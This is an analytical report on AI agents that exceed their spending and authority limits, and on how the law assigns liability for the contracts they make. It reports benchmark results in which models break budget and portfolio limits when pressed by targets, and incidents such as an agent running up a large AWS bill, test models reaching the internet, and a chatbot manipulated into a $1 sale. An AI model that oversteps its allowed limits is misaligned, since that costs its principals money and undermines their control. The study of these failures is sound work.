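The condition "if applied" is also harder to meet than it sounds. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the real internet, and found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. That incident happened in January, but Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, so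 detection took about seven months even though the record already existed.

The companies' logs may contain far more incidents than the public lists. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from internal testing and real use, according to Axios reporting summarised in Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. That number includes minor misbehaviour as well as serious cases, so it isn't comparable with METR's 44.

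### A shop run by an agent

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes two limits from its instructions. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The inventory held about 30 of each product, and the agent was not to place orders "excessively larger than this".

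A program can check the first limit but not the second. If the agent had ordered 45 cans of a drink, one reviewer might have called it a breach and another a reasonable bet on a popular product. This makes it hard to calculate a breach rate for the shop, even with a complete record of its orders.

*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) recounts that the shop lost money, but this does not show that the agent exceeded its authority. It was allowed to set prices, so selling something too cheaply was a failure of care, like the overpriced server lease. The same is true of much that happened when a Claude agent ran a vending business for The Wall Street Journal. Wang and colleagues report that, over three weeks, customers persuaded it to set prices to zero and give away stock. It also bought a live fish, and the business eventually went broke.

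Anthropic's own later results were better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the agent customer-tracking software, and the project expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Because Anthropic kept changing the setup, we can't tell which change helped. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Profit is a poor measure of obedience in all these versions, because an agent can make money on an order it had no authority to place.

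### Bargaining under a budget

Simulated negotiations give clearer numbers because the researchers set exact limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave each buyer's agent a budget and told it to accept only deals within that budget. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and told it not to sell below that.

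The researchers ran each product at five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the only outcome that respects both limits is no deal. The results, averaged over all budgets, were:

| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller went below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
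| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate how often the agents went over budget when money was tight. No buyer did so when it could afford the retail price, so every breach happened at the three lower budgets. The rate at those budgets was probably at least two-thirds higher than the average, which would be almost 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 4.5% for o3.

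An agent can also have a low rate of breaking limits because it rarely agrees to any deal. GPT-4o-mini has the best score for buyers, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than most models at every budget. A principal deciding whether to trust an agent would also want to know how many good deals it missed.

The main results count overspends without measuring their size, so an agent that pays $1 too much for a phone scores the same as one that pays $10,000 too much for a house. The study does show that an agent with a generous limit can make a bad purchase without exceeding it. When budgets were above the retail price, some buyers' agents revealed the budget early, and the seller's agent then asked for more than the list price and got it.

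Later tests have refined what counts as a breach. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) records a critical violation when an agent accepts or offers a price worse than its limit. Offers count because the other side can accept them, which ends the negotiation at that price. If an agent with a $500 budget offers $600, its principal is relying on the seller to refuse.

### When the goal conflicts with the limit

The most worrying results come from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026). The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simulated economic roles such as managing an investment portfolio or setting wages. For the same decision, the pressure to break a rule could come from the user, from someone else in the simulation, or only from the agent's own performance target.

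In one set of cases, an agent had to reach a return target without putting more than a permitted share of the portfolio, such as 20%, into a risky asset. Without being asked to, two of the eight models exceeded that limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%. When the user explicitly asked them to exceed the limit, none of the eight complied. Models may have learned to refuse requests that sound improper without learning to check their own plans as strictly. If our firm's purchasing agent is similar, it would refuse an order to ignore the $10,000 limit but might exceed it when told to have a server running by Monday.

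Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 rounds with a memory of earlier rounds, raising the target every ten. All eight models stayed within the portfolio limit for the first ten rounds. When the target then rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%, and it was 84% in the last ten rounds. No model broke the limit in a control version where the target never rose, so the rising target caused the breaches. Seven of the eight models went from no violations to at least 90% at the first increase, so a supervisor would have had little basis for predicting the eleventh round from the first ten.

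The same model can stay within one limit and break another. In the wage-setting test, the final target was 2,200 yuan, about 5% below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in the last stage, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. However, GPT-5.4 broke the portfolio limit in every round after the first target increase.

These rates probably overstate how often the agents would break limits in ordinary work. The researchers set targets that no permitted action could reach, which most employers would not knowingly do. They also calculated the rates only over the actions an agent took, so an agent that declines to act nine times and breaks a rule the tenth time has a violation rate of 100%.

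Whether an agent holds back can also depend on how permissive its instructions are. *Preference Is Not Permission* gave shopping agents standing instructions at five levels, from cautious to permissive, and tested whether they still held back when they had weak grounds for buying. At the permissive end, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 almost always held back, while the "mini" models hardly ever did. A small model tested only with cautious instructions could therefore look much safer than it is for a user who has told it to stop asking questions.

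The best current models do very well when the task is simply to pay correctly. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none paid wrongly or went over budget. The older models in the negotiation study did much worse, but the tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Eighty tasks is still a small sample. Even if each one offered a real chance to overspend, zero errors in 80 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.7% (the 95% upper confidence bound), or about 37 errors in 1,000 purchases.

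The differences between current models are also very large. On the benchmark's 26 adversarial tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A firm that tests one model and later switches to a cheaper one from the same company would have to test again. (A second payment may also fit comfortably within the budget, so a count of budget errors alone would miss it.)

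### What the figures leave out

No incident collection records how many actions agents took within their authority, so we can't turn incident counts into a rate. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The count could have risen because agents behaved worse, because more people used them or because people posted about them more. The last two could raise the count even if each action were as safe as before.

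A list of failures can also understate the problem. The observatory relies on posts on X, so it only counts an incident if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and writes about it publicly. If agents took 100 million actions in July, for example, 300 incidents would be a rate of three per million actions. But if people posted about only one in every 1,000 incidents, the true rate would be three per thousand. Both the number of actions and the share posted are hypothetical, but nobody knows the real figures well enough to rule out either rate.

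The public record probably also overrepresents dramatic breaches, because small ones can go unnoticed or unreported. People quickly notice a deleted database, but a firm that overpays slightly every month may never find out. If our firm discovered the server lease on Monday and cancelled it, the firm would have no reason to tell anyone.

The record also makes detection look faster than it is, because it still lacks the breaches that take the longest to detect. A list that Anthropic compiled in July would not have included its incident from January.

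Even recorded incidents often lack the details needed to work out the cost. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* describes agents making unauthorised credit card purchases, but its AI-generated summary omits the number of purchases and the amounts. We can't tell from such an entry whether the usual overspend is closer to Fowler's $31 or Heyneman's $31,000.

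Tests avoid most of these problems, but the detailed tests mainly cover older models. All nine models in the negotiation study came out before the summer of 2025, so its figures almost certainly overstate how often the best current models would break a simple budget. But small, cheap models remain attractive for routine purchases, and the *Agent Money Benchmark* suggests some of them are still easy to exploit.

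Most of the tests also give one agent one clearly stated limit, but a firm's purchasing agent may share its budget with other agents, work through an employee's account and keep working for days after someone changes the limit. A better score on a stated budget is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in those situations, so the tests probably understate how often a system of agents would overspend.

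## When is the principal bound by what the agent agreed?

We have assumed so far that the server supplier can hold the firm to its $18,000 lease. Under most of the rules below it can, even though the firm never wanted a lease that large. But the rules bind the firm for different reasons, and some let it cancel the lease if it objects quickly or if the supplier should have realised something was wrong. Most of these rules come from the US and other common-law countries, and the result could differ elsewhere.

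### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

An agent has actual authority, under the American Law Institute's influential summary of US case law, when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other carriers charge $100 and $75. The manager said nothing about price, but the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx because the document was urgent and FedEx was an ordinary way to send it.

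Similarly, if a human buyer could reasonably have read the firm's ambiguous limit as applying to each payment, the lease was authorised and the firm pays. If the limit clearly covered the total, the agent had no actual authority and the supplier has to rely on apparent authority.

Apparent authority has to come from the firm's own words or conduct, so the agent's assurance that it can sign is not enough. If the firm gave the agent a company account and paid for its earlier orders, that is fairly good evidence of apparent authority, though it would be weaker if those orders had all been for $50 cables. A $10,000 limit on what the agent may spend doesn't help the firm if the supplier had no way of knowing about it.

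This rule protects everyone who deals with agents, though it may seem hard on the firm. Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could always escape a contract by citing a private limit on the agent's authority, they would keep the profitable contracts and disown the others. Third parties could then never rely on an agent, and having one would be much less useful.

The firm can also become bound later, through ratification. If it learns the important facts and accepts the lease, by words or by conduct, the lease binds it as though the agent had been authorised from the start. It must accept or reject the whole lease, so it can't keep the server for one month at $1,500 and reject the other eleven.

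### Why software is an awkward agent

These rules were made for people. In law, an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot. Software also has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court applying the test for actual authority would probably have to ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed.

A larger problem is who pays when the agent oversteps. If an employee signs a lease without any authority, actual or apparent, the employer owes nothing, but the supplier can usually claim its loss from the employee, because anyone who acts as an agent implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The threat of such claims also gives human agents a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no money to pay a claim and nothing to lose from a lawsuit. Kolt (2026) doubts more generally that incentives,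 monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

It is unclear whose agent an AI system would be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, notes that the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it and the user all shape what it does. When the developer's and user's instructions conflict, the developer's usually take priority for safety and security reasons. A human agent, by contrast, is supposed to be loyal to one principal unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise.

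The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would then take full responsibility for what its AI does. In its example, a literary agency called LitAI has an AI that pitches manuscripts to publishers, and the writer's agent would be LitAI rather than the software. If the same reasoning applies to the server lease, a supplier who cannot hold the firm to the deal could claim against the AI provider. The firm might also have a claim if the provider broke its duties to the firm. However, the paper notes that providers often cap their liability in their terms of service, so the firm may recover little.

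### The dog that fetches beer

On a simpler view, an AI system is an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent. Powell, in an article on agency law and AI, notes that the Restatement treats computer programs this way. The Restatement gives the example of a dog trained to fetch beer, which is not its owner's agent, however reliably it fetches, because a dog is not a person.

On this view, the question of whether the firm's purchasing agent had authority to sign doesn't arise, just as it wouldn't for a fax machine that sent an order. The firm set the system going, so the acceptance is the firm's own. A software malfunction has the same consequences for the firm as a fault in any other tool, even if nobody could have predicted it. The firm could still use the ordinary defences of contract law, such as mistake, but it couldn't escape the contract just by showing that the agent exceeded its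 limit.

In the usual case the two views lead to the same result. They differ mainly when the supplier has nothing to go on except what the agent itself said:

| What the supplier knew on Friday | Under agency rules | If the AI is an instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm had paid for similar orders by the same agent | The firm pays, through apparent authority | The firm pays |
| Only the agent's own statement that it could sign | The firm probably owes nothing, and the supplier bears its own loss | The firm probably pays |
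| The firm had capped the agent's total orders at $10,000 | The firm owes nothing | The firm probably owes nothing, because the supplier knew the acceptance was a mistake |

The Davos sponsorship, which Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed by text while he slept, may belong in the second row. If the businessman on the other side had no sign from Heyneman himself that the agent could make such a deal, Heyneman would have a good defence under agency rules. If the agent was merely his instrument, the texts were his own, much as if he had sent them. (Swiss law might apply to that deal, so this is only an illustration.)

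The two views also lead to different results when the deal turns out well for the firm. Suppose the second row applies and server prices double over the weekend. Under agency rules, the firm could ratify the lease on Monday and keep the lower price, unless the supplier had already withdrawn. If the agent is an instrument, both sides were bound at 18:00 on Friday, so the firm doesn't need to ratify the lease and the supplier can't withdraw.

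The instrument view puts a lot of risk on the user because an AI agent, unlike a fax machine, can negotiate and choose between suppliers. But the user chose to deploy the agent and benefits from it, while the supplier cannot see its instructions. The instrument view also fits the existing statutes better. Agency law is still useful for working out what the supplier could reasonably have believed, which a court must also consider when deciding whether a mistake was obvious.

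### Electronic agents in US statutes

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can act without a person reviewing each step, but the drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated that AI might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt if it did.

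Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The same applies when an electronic agent deals with a person. The firm therefore cannot avoid the lease by showing that nobody had read the draft at 18:00 on Friday. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can include an act carried out through an electronic agent.

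Under the statute, the effect of the acceptance depends on the circumstances and on other law, so a court could still consider whether the supplier knew about the limit. If the supplier knew of nothing unusual, the firm would almost certainly have to pay.

The statute has a rule for errors, but it is unlikely to help the firm. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it and the individual promptly reports it. The typical case is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website without a confirmation page. In the server lease, the firm's own agent made the error without any individual typing anything.

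### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to how the articles should work.

Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the system's actions. Article 7 attributes those actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

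To identify that person, the guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. In our example, all three point to the firm. The user need not have known about the particular action. The AI provider is usually not bound, although the firm keeps any claim it has against the provider.

Article 7 only attributes the acceptance to a person rather than to the system. It does not replace agency law and is not meant to decide who is liable. But the guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. So under Articles 5 and 7 and ordinary contract law, the firm would normally have to pay for the lease.

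Article 8 offers a limited escape. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought existing contract law was enough and worried that a special rule might interfere with it. Where a country adopts it, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's acceptance if both of these conditions hold:

- The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

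For the first condition, a court would consider what the firm could reasonably have expected, not what it actually expected. Relevant factors can include the nature of the contract, the type of transaction, normal practice in the trade and any information the firm had about how the system works. A firm that wrote a vague limit into a prompt would have some difficulty arguing that an overspend was beyond reasonable expectation, because agents are known to exceed such limits, and each published incident makes the argument harder. A firm that had enforced the limit in its ordering software and tested it would have a better argument if the software failed anyway.

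Even if the firm meets the first condition, it would probably fail the second, because a 12-month server lease at $1,500 a month is an ordinary transaction. The supplier had no reason to doubt the agent's authority, so the firm pays. The outcome could change if the firm had told the supplier about the $10,000 limit or if the agent had ordered 400 servers for an office of 20 people.

Article 8 also covers programming errors and outside interference. If someone hijacked the agent with a planted instruction, the firm could more easily argue that it did not expect the lease. It would still have to show that the supplier knew or should have known this, which may be impossible if the order looked normal. The article therefore protects a supplier that acted in good faith, whatever caused the agent's action.

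It is unclear whether any country has enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview, dated 1 September, lists no enactments, but it has no column for this model law, so it might omit an early adopter. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a second route to adoption, a statute the Commonwealth has drafted to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. In July 2026, UNCITRAL included automated contracting in decisions about its future work.

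### Letting the parties write the rule

In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for the digital assistants that consumers use to make contracts. The rules cover both the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the effects of using the assistant to buy things. The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can put into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May, which the institute has not yet approved.

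Like the Model Law, the draft starts from the rule that each business bears the legal effects of what its own system does. It then offers several ways to exclude an "unexpected outcome", with three possible definitions of that term. Under the first, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the parties' contract. Under the second, it is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it. Under the third, it is unexpected if it departs from the settings the user chose, as long as the user chose them in line with the contract.

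The choice of definition could decide who pays for the server. If the firm's contract with the supplier caps automated orders at $10,000 in total, the lease is unexpected under the first definition, and the supplier can't complain because it agreed to the cap. Without such a cap, the firm would probably have to pay under the first two definitions, but under the third it might avoid paying because of a limit in its own software that the supplier never saw. A supplier should therefore be reluctant to accept the third definition unless it can check the limit before each deal, for instance in a signed record of the agent's authority.

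### Chatbots and trading programs in real disputes

The best-known case is Moffatt v Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal, decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused his request because its policy did not allow such requests after travel. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct policy.

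Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation, although it is often described as holding a company to its chatbot's promise. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The server supplier could fall back on a similar claim if it cannot enforce the lease. If the firm's agent wrongly said that it could sign any order, and the supplier spent $400 preparing the machine, the supplier might recover the $400, but not $18,000 for a lease that never bound the firm. The decision does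 not bind other courts.

In 2026, a chatbot at the car dealership BMW Toronto made an offer of $27,162.79. A price worked out to the cent looks calculated, so a customer has some reason to take it seriously. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California agreed to sell a new SUV for $1 after a user had instructed it to agree with anything he said. No reasonable customer would think the dealer meant that. The BMW figure may still have been only an estimate, so to enforce it as a contract, a customer would have to show that it was a firm offer and that they accepted it before the dealership withdrew it.

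Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore case, involved programs on both sides of the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. On 19 April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off much of the normal supply of orders. The platform then wrongly treated two other customers' collateral as insufficient and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, to close their positions. With hardly any other sellers left, it bought from B2C2, whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when market data was missing. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, at about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

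Quoine noticed and reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld, by four to one, the finding that the reversal breached the contract. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, and it had no contractual right to cancel them. So although Quoine caught the problem within a day, there was no period in which it was entitled to reverse the trades.

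Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Because a program cannot have knowledge, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had included the fallback price as a precaution, and the majority found he had not set it to exploit someone else's mistake. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought it obvious that a serious error had occurred.

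Article 8 might make such an argument easier, since it requires only that the other party should have known. But under either Article 8 or the majority's approach, it is hard to say what a business "knows" when an AI agent negotiates for it. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so the programmer's intentions explained its prices fairly well. The developers of a language model cannot foresee each deal in the same way. Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, and the firm's agent mentions the $10,000 limit to it. The information is now in the supplier's system, but no employee has read it. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule for attributing a state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to judges.

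### When the buyer is the US government

US federal procurement law protects suppliers much less. An agreement does not bind the government if the representative who made it lacked the authority to do so, however convincing that authority seemed. Anyone who deals with the government bears this risk. In Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill (1947), a government insurer's local representatives told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was covered. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court rejected the farmers' claim because the regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

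Section 1.602-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long governed the ratification of such agreements. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the section number may differ in an agency's current text. Under the traditional rule, an official with the power to ratify can do so only if the government has received a benefit or is about to receive one, the price is fair and reasonable, and the contract was otherwise proper. Funds must also have been available when the original agreement was made and still be available at ratification.

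Suppose a federal employee with no authority to sign an $18,000 lease uses an AI agent that accepts one. The definition refers to the "Government representative" who made the agreement, which would presumably be the employee, since the software is not a person. The agency owes the $18,000 only if it ratifies the agreement. Otherwise, the supplier bears any loss it cannot recover elsewhere. A supplier that begins work on Friday evening therefore takes a risk it wouldn't normally take with a private customer.

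### What changes while the firm waits

A private firm can become bound by a lease it might have rejected if it waits too long. Suppose the supplier is new and cannot show apparent authority, so under agency rules the firm is not bound on Friday. If the reviewer finds the lease at 09:00 on Monday and writes to the supplier at 09:15 to reject it, the firm has a strong case. But if someone with power to approve the lease learns of it and lets the firm use the server for two weeks without objecting, the supplier can argue that the firm ratified it.

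Silence doesn't usually count as ratification until the firm knows the important facts, so its silence during the 63 hours before the review is unlikely to count. But a firm that never checks what its agent signs can't expect to rely on its ignorance forever, because a court might decide that it knowingly took the risk. The case is harder if a second AI agent reviews the orders and flags the lease in a report that nobody opens, because a court would have to decide whether the firm knew about the lease.

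Automatic payments make this worse. If the accounting software pays the first $1,500 invoice before anyone has looked at the lease, the payment looks like consent to the supplier, even though the firm has not knowingly accepted anything.

The supplier may also act on the deal in the meantime. By Monday it may have turned away another customer, and by the end of the month it may have bought equipment for the contract. If the firm knew that the supplier was relying on the lease and said nothing, it may lose the right to deny that the agent had authority. Courts are also less willing to release a party from a mistaken contract once the other side has relied on it. If the firm was already bound on Friday, an early call might still persuade the supplier to cancel while doing so costs little. (The firm may also be able to dispute a payment even where the contract binds it, but those rights have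 their own deadlines.)

Some of the European Law Institute's draft terms release a firm from an unexpected outcome only if it gives prompt notice. In the strictest version, a firm that fails to report such an outcome promptly remains bound by it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner do not define "promptly" in hours, so businesses that use this term should probably add a time limit and specify whether it runs from when the agent acts or from when the firm discovers the action. If the limit were 48 hours from the action, the Monday review would come too late.

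Tolerating one breach can also help bind the firm to the next. Suppose the agent has an internal limit of $10,000 but places three orders of about $15,000 with the same supplier over the spring, and the firm pays each time because the equipment turns out to be useful. When the agent signs an $18,000 lease in June, the supplier can point to those payments as good reason to believe that the firm allows orders of this size, even though the internal limit has not changed.

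## Why does late discovery cost more?

Late discovery raises the cost of a breach in two ways. While nobody has noticed, the agent can keep adding new losses, and the principal's chances of undoing the old ones expire. The two often happen together, but a simple formula separates them:

loss = fixed commitment + (loss rate × detection delay) − what can still be recovered

- The **fixed commitment** is what the principal owes from the original act, such as the $18,000 under our firm's server lease. It doesn't grow with time.
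- The **loss rate** is how much the agent adds per hour while it keeps going. It is zero if the agent signs one lease and then does nothing else, and $50 an hour if the agent has left $50-an-hour servers running.
- The **detection delay** runs, as before, from the breach until someone able to stop it knows of it.
- **What can still be recovered** includes free cancellation, refunds, successful payment disputes, and anything the principal gains by using or reselling what the agent bought.

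The last part also depends on the delay, because most ways of recovering money have a deadline. Each extra hour therefore costs the firm that hour's new losses plus the value of any remedy that expires during it. Unlike new losses, which often build up gradually, a remedy can expire all at once. If the supplier allows free cancellation for 48 hours, the firm loses $18,000 when that period ends.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that the loss rate is constant and that losses stop as soon as someone notices. If the reviewer needs another ten minutes to suspend the agent, the losses during those minutes count too.

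### A network scan on rented servers

On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running the internet's routing technology. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces its message. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network, and it asked an administrator to register it because its instructions kept it from writing code. It also mentioned a deadline, because its access key for Amazon's cloud service AWS would expire the following week. The members told it to read the registration guide.

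The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent decided the scan needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. This would let it scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. DN42 is small, and people discussing the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the servers and everything that came with them.

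The operator noticed about a day later, when several charges appeared on their credit card, and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

The original bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, if an alert had come after ten minutes and the operator had stopped everything immediately, the cost would have been about $45. That is almost $6,490 less than the original bill and about $1,850 less than the reduced one.

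The real hourly rate rose with each new copy of the servers. If the agent added copies at a steady pace from the start, the total cost would have grown with the square of the time. The first ten minutes would have cost about 30 cents, the first 12 hours about $1,630 and the last 12 hours about $4,900, so even a fairly slow alert would have saved most of the money. If the agent made most of its copies early, the cost would have built up more evenly. The servers may also have run for less than 24 hours, which would make the true hourly rate higher.

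Kelly points out on the blog of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own messages. The public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any spending alerts. These accounts don't mention a spending limit either, so the agent may have used its authority badly without exceeding it. But the bill would have grown just as it did if the operator had set a limit of $100 and the agent had ignored it.

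The members of DN42 knew about the agent long before its operator knew about the bill, but they couldn't shut it down, and some had little interest in saving its operator money. The section headings in Lan Tian's post include "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is outgoing traffic, which cloud companies usually charge for). If members managed to make the agent send more data, its operator lost money faster.

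A thief with an agent's credentials can spend even faster. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models, which they could do without setting up servers of their own. The agency was charged $14,000 in a single day, an average of at least $583 an hour.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

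The same problem arose in automated trading long before AI agents. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute. The program only followed fixed rules, but the case is unusually well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it. The details below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

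Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so that server still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on that feature. The feature had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the feature. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old feature on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

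Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. The loss came from getting out of these positions. Stopping the program after ten minutes would have saved roughly $358 million at the average rate of loss, although the actual loss depended on how prices moved.

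Senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account almost as soon as the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from, and Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. Much of the 45 minutes was therefore response time, which the simple formula leaves out.

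In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the old feature then started running on those servers too. A rushed response can raise the loss rate, so it may be better to disconnect an agent before looking for the cause.

Knight also had an earlier chance to prevent this. From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees about an error in the program, but staff didn't generally read such messages when they arrived. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no system enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

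### How long a payment can be undone

At Knight, most of the cost of delay came from new trades. In other cases the agent acts only once, and what matters is how long the principal has to undo it. That depends mainly on how the agent paid and where the customer lives:

| Payment or contract | Time to undo it | Who usually bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card (US consumer) | A written dispute must reach the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge | If the charge was unauthorised, the cardholder pays at most $50 and the issuer or merchant the rest. If it was authorised, the cardholder pays, unless the goods were wrong or never came |
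| Debit card or electronic transfer (US consumer) | The customer should report an error within 60 days of the statement, and a lost or stolen card or password within two business days | The bank bears most of an unauthorised transfer. The customer pays if they gave the agent their login |
| Wire transfer (US) | Until the bank acts on the order. After that, the sender usually needs other banks or the recipient to cooperate | The sender, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
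| Cryptocurrency | None once the network has confirmed the transfer, unless the recipient sends it back | The owner of the wallet |
| Cloud rental by the hour | The customer can stop future charges at any time, but usually has no right to a refund for past use | The customer, minus any credit the provider chooses to give |
| Online purchase (EU or UK consumer) | 14 days, which start at delivery for most goods and at the agreement for most services | The seller refunds the price. The buyer often pays for the return |

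The first two rows come from two US consumer rules, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for electronic transfers. A customer who reports a debit transfer late can lose much more than one who reports it at once. According to a legal article on Mondaq, liability for unauthorised transfers is typically capped at $500, but only if the customer gives adequate notice. Someone who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can be liable without a cap for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

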